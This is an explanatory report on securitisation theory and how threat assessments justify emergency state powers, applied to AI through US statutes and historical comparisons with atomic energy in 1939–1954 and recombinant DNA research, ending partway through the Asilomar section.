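# Securitisation of AI risk: how threat assessments come to justify emergency state powers

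## What securitisation means and how to recognise it

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept that an issue threatens survival and justifies measures that ordinary politics would not allow. In June 2026, for example, warnings about two artificial intelligence (AI) models from the American company Anthropic led to a federal export order against both. Officials had accepted the warnings, and the government had a law under which it could act. Scholars of international relations coined the term to study how alarm about a threat leads to the use of state power. They have since applied it to migration, terrorism, epidemics and climate change, and more recently to AI.

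### The Copenhagen account

The standard definition comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Their approach is known as the Copenhagen School, after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where it took shape. At the time, scholars disagreed over whether the study of security should stay limited to armies and invasions or, as a newer generation wanted, also cover poverty, human rights and the environment. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would include almost any subject, provided that someone presents it as a matter of survival. They asked how a community comes to treat an issue that way, and left aside whether it is right to.

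Their account has five parts, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online reference entry, sets out with page references to the book:

- A speaker, or securitising actor, declares that something faces destruction. The speaker usually holds office or some other authority, because a claim from such a person carries weight.
- The existential threat is the danger the speaker names. The speaker presents it as urgent, so that waiting for normal procedure would mean acting too late.
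- The referent object is the thing under threat, and it needs a recognised claim to survive. Often it is the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or an ecosystem.
- The audience consists of those whose acceptance the speaker needs, for instance the public, a legislature or senior officials.
- The exceptional measure is something the audience would have refused in normal times, such as a suspension of civil rights or the use of force.

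The mechanism comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people can change a state of affairs by speaking, as when they say "I do" at a wedding or name a ship. Austin's successors call this a speech act, and Wæver treated the claim "this is a matter of security" as one. When someone with standing makes that claim and the relevant audience accepts it, the rules for handling the issue change.

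Most issues never reach government. Some become political, which means that officials decide on them, spend money on them and argue about them in the open. A securitised issue has left those procedures behind, at least in part. How much harm an issue causes is a poor guide to where it ends up. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde compared road accidents, which killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, with terrorist attacks, which killed about 5,300 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments left the first to traffic law and went to war over the second. (The comparison is a little unfair, since terrorists adapt and a single attack could be far worse than the average. Claims about AI have the same feature: they mostly concern harms that have not happened yet, and past deaths say little about them.)

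The definition covers threats that are imaginary, exaggerated or real, so describing AI as securitised does not show that the alarm is false.

### Why a warning is not yet securitisation

Anyone can claim that AI may destroy a state or a species. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call such a claim a securitising move, and reserve the word securitisation for a move that the relevant audience has accepted. Their threshold for acceptance is fairly low, because the claim only has to win enough agreement to make an emergency measure defensible, whether or not the government adopts one. By this definition, an issue could stay securitised for years without any new power appearing. This is a problem for anyone studying those powers, and the practical solution is to record acceptance and new powers separately.

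Research on AI often stops at the first stage. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded twenty-five texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press, and distinguished a logic of threat from a logic of risk. A text that uses the logic of threat names an adversary, stresses urgency and supports exceptional measures. One that uses the logic of risk describes diffuse future dangers, often without an enemy, and proposes precautions such as monitoring, safety margins and regulation. The code "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. "Risk" was the more common code overall (1,135 passages against 383), but after adjusting for that, regulation still appeared with risk about three times as often as with threat. Two of the texts fitted neither logic and treated AI as an ordinary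 policy matter.

These counts come from documents that the researchers picked by hand. They are good evidence of what influential Americans were claiming and the vocabulary they used, but they cannot show that Congress, a court or the public accepted any of it. The definition of securitisation is also disputed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count talk of risk as a second form of securitisation, whereas on a strict reading of the 1998 book, a precautionary rule that passes through normal procedure is ordinary politics. The stricter reading seems more useful for a study of emergency powers, because otherwise every safety regulation would count as a case.

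### Security as routine: Bigo and the Paris School

Didier Bigo, a French political sociologist, doubts that speeches are decisive in turning an issue into a security matter. In a 2002 article on immigration, he described a field of security professionals, including police officers, intelligence analysts, border guards and private contractors, who compete for budgets, missions and the authority to define dangers. Each group tends to describe a problem in terms that its own tools can handle. An agency with a watch list, for example, looks for people to put on it. Over time, routine work with forms, risk scores and data-sharing agreements turns a group or a technology into a security matter without anyone announcing an emergency. Scholars call this approach the Paris School.

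Securitisation can be easier to recognise in administrative changes than in speeches, as the European Union's Eurodac database shows. In 2003 member states began storing asylum seekers' fingerprints in Eurodac to settle which country should handle a claim. Since 2015 police forces have been able to search it in criminal and terrorism investigations. The states passed laws for each stage, so the change was public. Someone could read years of speeches without finding the moment at which asylum came to be treated as a threat to survival, but the change in who could search the database is easy to see.

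Suppose a government sets up a register of companies that train very large AI models. A Copenhagen School researcher would look for the speech or official finding that justified it, the danger and referent object named there, and a sign of acceptance, such as a vote, a court ruling or an opposition party that stopped objecting. A Paris School researcher would ask which agency runs the register, whether that agency lobbied for it, how many staff it has, who else can see the data, and whether officials use the entries for decisions the register wasn't designed to inform. If the register began as a statistical exercise and an intelligence service later gained access, the Copenhagen School researcher might find no securitisation, while the Paris School researcher would find a clear case.

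Researchers who look only at declarations will miss powers that grow without being announced, while those who look at routine practice have trouble saying where security work ends and ordinary administration begins. Wæver has objected that treating securitisation purely as practice or process would oblige the researcher to record every interaction between people, and would replace the question of who is responsible with an account of causes. That objection has some force, but it applies more to unlimited use of the approach than to the study of a particular database.

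### Balzacq's criticism and Vuori's reply

Thierry Balzacq criticised the Copenhagen account on different grounds, arguing that Wæver had reduced securitisation to what the speaker does and left the audience no real part. In 2005 he proposed treating it as a strategic practice, closer to persuasion. Whether a claim succeeds then depends on the circumstances, what the audience already fears and believes, and how much power the speaker and audience each have. The same warning about AI might fail one month and succeed the next if a major cyberattack happens in between, or it might persuade defence officials but not a committee responsible for economic growth.

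Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, defends the older account with a distinction from Austin. An illocutionary act is what a person does by convention in saying something, such as promising, marrying or declaring war. A perlocutionary effect is what the person brings about by saying it, such as fear or agreement, and no convention can guarantee it. Deterrence is a perlocutionary effect, since no form of words can make an enemy feel deterred. Some securitisation, however, works by convention and changes rights and duties. A president who signs a valid emergency declaration immediately changes what officials may lawfully do, even if the public stays calm, whereas a scientist who terrifies a television audience changes nobody's legal position. Vuori thinks Balzacq's approach conflates these two kinds of effect.

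The distinction yields two audiences, which other scholars call the political and the legal audience. The political audience can give moral support, which speakers need as political cover. The legal audience can grant the new rights and duties. For AI this is the most practical result of the debate, because a warning may convince most of the public and still lead to no new powers if it doesn't persuade the people with legal authority. Those people are also sometimes persuaded when most of the public is not.

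Vuori adds that any such act can fail, and that the audience can refuse it. A failed move becomes part of the context in which people hear the next one, and an audience that has caught a speaker in a pretence may disbelieve that speaker later. Both sides accept that context matters, but they disagree about whether it explains the result. Vuori argues that if context produced securitisation, nobody would be responsible for it.

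The reply gives a good way to identify what changed and who changed it, but it does less to explain why one warning succeeded where another failed. Vuori concedes that it is easier to see what securitisation does to a context than what in the context brought it about. Anyone comparing countries or decades needs to know what brought it about, so Balzacq's questions about timing, mood and power are still necessary.

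Scholars also disagree about what makes a securitisation successful. Rita Floyd, a scholar of security ethics, argued in 2016 that it succeeds when somebody acts differently and justifies the action by the threat. Vuori rejects change in behaviour as a test, because an issue's status can change while policy stays the same, and policy can change for other reasons. Floyd's test is more practical for studying emergency powers, because researchers can find and date an order or a statute. The second half of her test is essential, however. If a government already wanted a chip factory and cited security when announcing it, the government has acted, but the threat may have had little to do with the decision.

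### Whether securitisation can be justified

The Copenhagen School has generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, arguing that security talk shuts down debate and concentrates power. Some critics reply that a danger such as climate change is grave enough to deserve exceptional treatment. Floyd has developed this argument into a theory of just securitisation, modelled on just war theory. Her first version, from 2011, had three conditions: an objective existential threat exists, the referent object is morally legitimate, and the response fits the threat.

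Floyd expanded the list in *The Morality of Security* (2019). Before a government securitises an issue, it must sincerely intend to protect the referent object, expect more good than harm, and have a reasonable chance of success compared with gentler alternatives. While the measures run, they should address only the threat in question, cause no more harm than necessary, and respect a set of basic human rights. Floyd also argues that a government has a duty to unwind the measures once the threat has gone.

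Floyd's first condition is the hardest to apply to AI. It requires a threat that objectively exists, and experts disagree about whether AI poses one. One could instead require a reasonable belief based on the best evidence, but the test would then depend on who collects the evidence and whether outsiders can check it. If nobody outside government may read an intelligence finding, citizens cannot use it to apply the test, even if it is true. Her other conditions are easier to apply, because one can usually tell whether an order was narrower than the alternatives, or whether it had an end date, without first settling how dangerous AI is.

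### Macrosecuritisation and desecuritisation

In most securitisation, the referent object is a state. Buzan and Wæver introduced the word macrosecuritisation in 2009 for cases where it is something larger, up to humanity as a whole, and where many smaller security claims are grouped under one great danger. During the Cold War, governments treated local conflicts and domestic policing as parts of a single global struggle. People make both kinds of claim about AI. Some say that a rival state will gain a decisive lead, and others that the technology endangers everybody. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the second kind of claim mainly among technical and scientific organisations. The two can coexist, but the first is a reason to race and keep secrets, while the second is a reason to cooperate with the rival. Attempts at macrosecuritisation often fail, as the political scientist Nathan Sears documented.

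Desecuritisation is the return of an issue from exceptional treatment to ordinary politics. It can happen when a court strikes a measure down, a law expires or is repealed, or people stop treating the matter as urgent. It is easily confused with a legislature writing an emergency measure into permanent law, which ends the emergency but keeps the power. Whether that counts as a return to normal politics or as the exception becoming normal depends partly on one's school of thought. It is therefore sensible to record what happened to the power as well as to the alarm.

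### What four American laws permit

Much of what has happened with AI and emergency power has happened in the United States, where a president who accepts a threat claim can choose from several statutes.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency. The declaration only makes available powers that Congress has already placed in other statutes. There are more than a hundred of these powers, and the president has to name the ones he means to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

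The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the best known of the laws that a US president can use after declaring a national emergency. The president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Most US financial sanctions are based on the Act. It does not cover purely domestic transactions, and Congress has exempted books, films and other informational material.

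The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from September 1950 and the Korean War. Three of its original seven parts, or titles, survive, as Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and to fulfil them ahead of other customers' orders.
- Title III lets the government pay for extra capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
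- Title VII holds the definitions and a mixed set of powers. The government can form voluntary agreements with industry, block certain corporate transactions, and demand information from businesses.

The president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency if he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", although the Act requires a stricter finding for scarce and critical materials. He can also demand whatever information he thinks necessary to administer the Act, with a maximum fine of $10,000 for refusal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A large AI company would hardly notice such a fine, so the power rests more on the legal duty to comply than on the penalty. The bill of that name would raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and confine Title I to declared national emergencies,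 natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee of the House of Representatives approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026.

Congress has broadened the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence, adding emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the law has become an all-purpose tool for presidents who want to steer the economy. He is a committed critic, but the record gives him some support. Title III has waivers for emergencies and severe shortfalls, and presidents of both parties have used them fairly regularly, including Biden for supply chains in 2023 and Trump for energy in April 2026.

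Congress also retains a check on the Act, at least in form, because most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. It has done so at least 53 times since 1950, though the powers lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025. They were next due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its stopgap text that August, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported a new use of the Act for fuel production in October, which implies that the powers continued.

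The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department permanent authority over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, and the department can use this authority without a declared emergency. It can require a licence for a type of product, for a destination or for a particular customer. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company alone, without a published rule. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual requirements of public comment and court review.

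Two of the four laws do not depend on a declaration, so anyone who searched only for declared emergencies would miss much of what the American state can do to an AI company. The history of the export law also fits Bigo's account fairly well. After an earlier statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the licensing system running for seventeen years by declaring an emergency under the 1977 Act and renewing it annually. Exporters filled in the same forms throughout. Congress made the licensing system permanent in 2018.

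These laws also complicate the idea of an audience. A president who declares an emergency is both the speaker and the person with legal authority, and Congress and the courts can object only afterwards. The people who need convincing are therefore more likely to be advisers, agency lawyers and the officials who draft the finding.

### Five questions and a scale

The same five questions can go to every case, whether it concerns uranium, genes, encryption or AI:

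1. Who assessed the threat, and on what evidence? A laboratory test that others can repeat differs from a secret estimate, and both differ from an open letter.
2. What did the speaker say was under threat? The answer separates claims about a state from claims about humanity.
3. Who had to accept the claim? This means the people with authority to act, and then anyone whose support they needed.
4. Which power followed, if any? The power may be new, or it may be an old one in a new use.
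5. What ended it? An expiry date, a court, a vote and a loss of interest are all possible, and so is the answer that nothing has.

The first question goes beyond the 1998 framework, which does not consider the quality of the evidence. A threat assessment is a judgement by experts or officials of how likely and how serious a danger is. The question is needed because the politician who makes a public claim often relies on an assessment by other people, and the claim can omit the assessment's caveats.

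The scale below gives a rough measure of how far the state went, which helps answer the fourth question. It is original to this report and has no standing in the literature.

| Step | Measure | What it means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The warning changes nothing in law or practice |
| 1 | Voluntary agreement | It promises something and can withdraw without legal penalty |
| 2 | Reporting duty | It must tell the state what it is doing, but may go on doing it |
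| 3 | Licensing | It may not act until the state permits it |
| 4 | Order against a firm | The state commands or forbids something to that company by name |
| 5 | Suspension of ordinary law | Normal rights or procedures cease to protect it, or anyone else |

The steps rank measures by how heavily they burden those they apply to, not by how many they affect or for how long. A reporting duty on a whole industry for twenty years may therefore matter more than an order against one firm for a fortnight. Some measures fit two steps, such as an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licensing requirement through an order against a particular firm. A high step does not prove securitisation, since states license pilots and pharmacists without claiming that survival is at stake. The step is evidence only when combined with the answers to the first three questions.

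### Why the cases without new powers count

To judge how reliably securitisation produces emergency powers, we need to know what share of warnings led to such powers. Tracing famous emergency powers back to earlier warnings does not measure this. Nearly every power would turn out to have followed a warning, so securitisation would look reliable even if most warnings led to no new powers.

The share of exceptional powers that were preceded by a warning can differ widely from the share of warnings that led to exceptional powers. In an invented set of 200 issues, 40 prompted serious warnings of catastrophe. Eight of those 40 led to exceptional powers, as did two of the 160 issues without a warning. A researcher who studies only the ten cases with exceptional powers finds that 80 per cent had a warning. A researcher who starts from the 40 warnings finds that 20 per cent led to exceptional powers.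 Both figures are correct, but only the second helps predict what will follow a new warning.

The example also helps readers avoid the opposite mistake. Without a warning, the chance of a new power was two in 160, or just over 1 per cent. A warning in this imaginary world therefore raises the chance sixteenfold, even though four warnings in five fail. Calculating this requires data on the issues that drew no warning as well as on the warnings that failed. The two powers that arrived without a warning are the sort of case Bigo would expect, and a study built around dramatic speeches would have missed them.

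Real cases are hard to count because failures are under-recorded, even when researchers look for them. A warning that led to a statute leaves records of hearings, votes and court cases, while one that officials ignored may leave only a letter in an archive. The cases compared with AI here are also well-known ones, so they cannot provide a true success rate. They can still show where alarms that led to lasting control diverged from comparable alarms that did not.

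## Atomic energy, 1939–1954: a scientists' warning and a state monopoly

A few physicists began to worry about uranium bombs early in 1939. Many of the physicists had wanted a quite different outcome, but by August 1946 the American government owned all the fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and could seek the death penalty for people who passed on information about it.

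### The physicists try to keep a secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried since 1933 about a possible chain reaction, in which a nucleus struck by one particle might release two, and each of those might strike another nucleus, so that the reaction would multiply. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought this chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

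News that uranium could split, or fission, reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

A chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released. By mid-March the Columbia group had estimated from its measurements that the number was about two, just enough to make a chain reaction look possible. Meanwhile, German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friends proposed that laboratories outside the dictatorships keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but delay printing and circulate the manuscripts privately.

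Prominent British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and expected reactors long before bombs. He also doubted that everyone would honour the pact, since as far as he knew its promoters were two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

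A similar scheme worked a year later. When Szilard raised secrecy with a government committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication, and within weeks he had stopped the sensitive ones, though he had no legal power to do so. As France was falling, Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. The proposal had hardly changed, so its success is good evidence for Balzacq's view that circumstances decide whether a warning succeeds.

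The physicists' silence may have mattered a good deal. Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and guessed that the Americans had a secret programme.

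### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

The best-known scientist in the world signed the warning, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939), dated 2 August. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Szilard drafted the letter, and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it on 11 October. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee with $6,000 to spend.

Officials moved slowly for two years after the letter, though people often describe it as the start of the bomb project. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's own 1945 account, puts all the uranium contracts approved by November 1941 at about $300,000, when a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Two assessments in 1941 did more than the letter to change minds. British scientists concluded that a bomb made from uranium-235, a rare form of the metal,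 was probably feasible, and a more cautious American review leaned toward the same conclusion. In December the government decided to enlarge the programme, and in 1942 the army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project.

Very few people saw these assessments. Roosevelt limited policy discussions to himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose.

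The scientists were right about the physics, which other laboratories could check, but wrong about Germany, whose bomb project never came close to a weapon. Einstein later said that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*). The American project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

### The Franck Report

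On 1 June 1945 a committee advising President Truman concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan without warning, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, considered the ways in which the country might protect itself alone and rejected each of them:

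- Secrecy would work for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts.
- The United States could not corner the supply of uranium, since the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had some.
- A bigger arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack, and might tempt a frightened rival to strike first.

The Franck Report of June 1945 estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

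That left international control, which required trust. The Franck Report therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island. Inspectors could later ration uranium ore or account for every pound mined. If agreement looked unlikely, the report found the case for early use even weaker, because using the bomb would start the arms race sooner. The scientists spoke for their own country and the rest of mankind, which makes the report an early attempt at macrosecuritisation. On 21 June the president's advisers confirmed their decision to use the bomb, and military censors later inked out parts of the report.

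### How a bill against secrecy became a secrecy law

After the war the army backed the May–Johnson bill, which its lawyers had drafted and which would have given the military a large role in atomic research. The project's scientists lobbied hard against it. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, offered a bill with civilian control and much less secrecy, and by the end of 1945 Truman had abandoned the army's version.

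Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, traces McMahon's bill month by month. In February 1946 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves did not think the spies had learned anything very important, but the story badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. In April a Senate committee gave the military a formal advisory role and added a severe secrecy clause. The House then added FBI investigations and the death penalty. Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

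The scientists thus won civilian control but lost the argument over secrecy. Secrecy prevailed less because of their own warning than because Groves, whose work depended on keeping secrets, raised a separate alarm about espionage. Bigo's account of security professionals fits him better than it fits the physicists.

### What the 1946 Act did

The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members appointed by the president, and gave it these powers:

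- The Commission became the owner of all fissile material, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. It had to compensate anyone who already held some.
- Nobody could transfer or export uranium or thorium that had left the ground, beyond trivial amounts, without a licence.
- Industrial use of atomic energy also needed a licence. Before granting one, the Commission had to report on that use to Congress and wait ninety days. Research was exempt, though researchers still depended on the Commission for material.
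- Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and Congress revoked existing patents of that kind, with compensation.

The licences belong at step 3 of the scale. The scale has no step for state ownership, which is more restrictive than licensing because companies could not own a bomb-scale plant on any terms. Yet Congress imposed this exceptional power through normal procedure, passing an ordinary statute after months of hearings.

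The Act also introduced "restricted data", which Congress defined by subject. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission had released it. In ordinary classification, by contrast, an official examines a document and decides that it is secret. On a literal reading of the Act, a physicist who worked out a new bomb design alone at home would immediately hold restricted data, although no official had seen it. Lawyers and historians call such information "born secret".

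Wellerstein says the drafters wanted the Commission to enforce secrecy without making anything inherently secret. A Physics World review of his later book reports his view that the wording could still be read as making some information inherently secret. Disclosure was a crime only if the person meant to harm the United States or help another nation, or had reason to believe the disclosure would do either. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the jury recommended it and the person had intended to injure the United States.

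### Loyalty investigations and Oppenheimer

Under the Act the FBI had to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of the Commission's employees, and of anyone to whom a contractor or licensee wanted to give restricted data. The Commission then decided who could have access. Scientists could lose their clearance, and with it the ability to do the work, without having committed a crime.

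The best-known case was J. Robert Oppenheimer's. He had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. The Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. Some charges concerned his ties to Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. Officials had known about most of these ties when they cleared him in 1943 and 1947. Other charges concerned his advice against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. After a closed hearing in the spring of 1954, a board of three found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners upheld the result four to one. In 2022 the secretary of energy vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

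The hearing matters here because Oppenheimer was one of the government's main assessors of the nuclear threat. Officials could use a rule against spies to remove an adviser whose policy views they disliked, and the charge about the hydrogen bomb suggests that some did.

### Why international control failed

In January 1946 the secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy on international control. The committee's consultants, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, commonly called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The authority would control the world's uranium and inspect plants that used it. Countries could use atomic energy for peaceful purposes, but none could make bombs. The consultants accepted that their plan would hasten the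 end of the American monopoly, but they thought that end was inevitable.

The plan and the 1946 Act both called for a single controller of the dangerous material, which would be an international body under the plan and the United States under the Act. Congress left room for international control. Any later treaty would override conflicting parts of the Act, and the ban on sharing industrial information with other nations would last only until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed.

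The negotiations did not produce such a treaty. Bernard Baruch, the financier who led the US delegation, presented a revised plan in June. Under it, the United States would keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had proved that it was not building any, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that the United States disarm first and that each state police itself. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, and by September Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight.

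Oppenheimer thought that Baruch's changes had wrecked the plan. Wellerstein is more sympathetic to Baruch, because later arms control ran into the same problems of inspection and punishment. He also points out that Stalin was secretly building a bomb and that real inspection would have required a much more open Soviet society. This seems the better explanation for the plan's failure, although American bomb tests during the negotiations are unlikely to have helped.

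### The 1954 Act and the *Progressive* case

Congress loosened the monopoly in stages. Public Law 235 (1951) allowed the government to share some restricted data with other nations, which the 1946 Act had denied even to Britain, a partner in the wartime project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made a private nuclear industry possible and let the United States share the technology abroad, as Buck explains in a history for the Energy Department. Companies could now own reactors under licence, though the government owned the fuel until 1964. The 1954 Act also kept the legal category of restricted data and the penalties for disclosing it.

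The strongest test of that rule came twenty-five years later, when the freelance writer Howard Morland wrote an article for the small magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said his information was already public. An editor sent the text to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, and the department replied that much of it was restricted data.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), a federal judge blocked publication of the technical parts of a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. Warren accepted that some of the information was public and that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he found that the article contained key concepts unavailable elsewhere, which could help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster. He also relied on the "disparity of risk" between wrongly stopping the magazine, which would damage press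 freedom in a way that people could later repair, and wrongly allowing publication, which might help to bring about a nuclear war.

The weakness of this argument is that it sets no minimum probability, so even a very unlikely danger could justify censorship if the possible harm is large enough. Warren's findings about the danger rested partly on statements from the government, which wanted the ban, and he declined to appoint a panel of independent experts. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the parties to settle, warned that recombinant DNA could one day raise the same problem.

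According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the government gave up after other publications printed the information. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and the magazine published in November. The rule had stopped a journalist from publishing for about seven months, but it could not keep the information secret. Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows information to be born secret.

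### Answers to the five questions

1. Physicists assessed the threat. Their evidence on chain reactions was repeatable, while their fear of a German bomb rested mostly on guesswork.
2. The 1939 warning concerned a German bomb. The Franck Report added the future of all nations, but the 1946 Act put the "common defense and security" of the United States first.
3. Roosevelt and a few advisers had to accept the wartime claim. After Hiroshima, Congress had to accept the need for permanent control, with the public watching.
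4. State ownership, licensing, secrecy and loyalty investigations followed.
5. Congress ended the state's monopoly on reactors in 1954 and on their fuel in 1964. Nothing has ended restricted data.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

Anyone who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI has to deal with a difference in who controls the technology at the start. Atomic energy began as a wartime state project, so in 1946 Congress was mostly deciding what to do with plants and material the government already had. Private companies built today's leading AI models, and a government that wanted the same control would have to take it from them.

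Uranium is also a scarce physical material. Inspectors can weigh it, and in the 1940s only enormous plants could turn it into bomb fuel. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy. The specialised chips used for training are a closer parallel to uranium, although companies buy them in large numbers for ordinary business.

By the time Congress debated atomic energy, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so legislators could disagree about secrecy or military control without having to decide whether the weapon worked. Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale still depend on forecasts and on inference from smaller incidents. Szilard's warning in 1939 similarly depended on calculation, and the government responded by setting up a committee and providing $6,000.

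## Gene splicing and encryption: alarms that did not bring lasting state control

In 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some experiments with spliced genes. In the 1990s intelligence and police agencies warned that criminals and foreign governments would use unbreakable codes to hide their communications. Both groups had expertise, and government officials listened to them. The biologists' warning led to national safety rules that officials soon relaxed. The agencies already had the power to license encryption exports, but by 2000 they had lost most of it.

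### The pause of 1974

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different species, and put the result into a bacterium, which copied it while multiplying. They called the product recombinant DNA. They usually used *E. coli*, many strains of which live in the human gut.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus was known to cause tumours in hamsters, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. Berg first dismissed the worry, then talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

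Three years later Berg chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to draw up guidelines.

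The pause that Berg's committee requested had no legal force, but scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* compared it with the physicists' attempt to keep fission results secret in 1939. Szilard was an outsider who asked for silence with no end date, and Joliot refused him. Berg's committee included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and would have to stop some of their own work, and it proposed a conference early the next year to reconsider the pause. These differences probably explain much of why the later pause succeeded.

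### Asilomar and the containment of risk

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They had to decide whether to end the pause, although nobody could say how dangerous the experiments were. They decided to match the strictness of the precautions to a rough estimate of the risk.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on leaving. The scientists also wanted biological containment, using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They put off a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

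Fear of state control helped the scientists agree. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how lawyers spent the third evening explaining negligence and liability. One suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. The scientists resolved to unite, and the next morning they approved the organisers' statement with only four or five votes against. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was one of the opponents. A new NIH committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

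### Weapons and the public

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and that the meeting would not address this. A working group had drafted a call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left it out of the final statement. Baltimore explained that some participants thought declaring any experiment off limits raised a question about freedom of inquiry.

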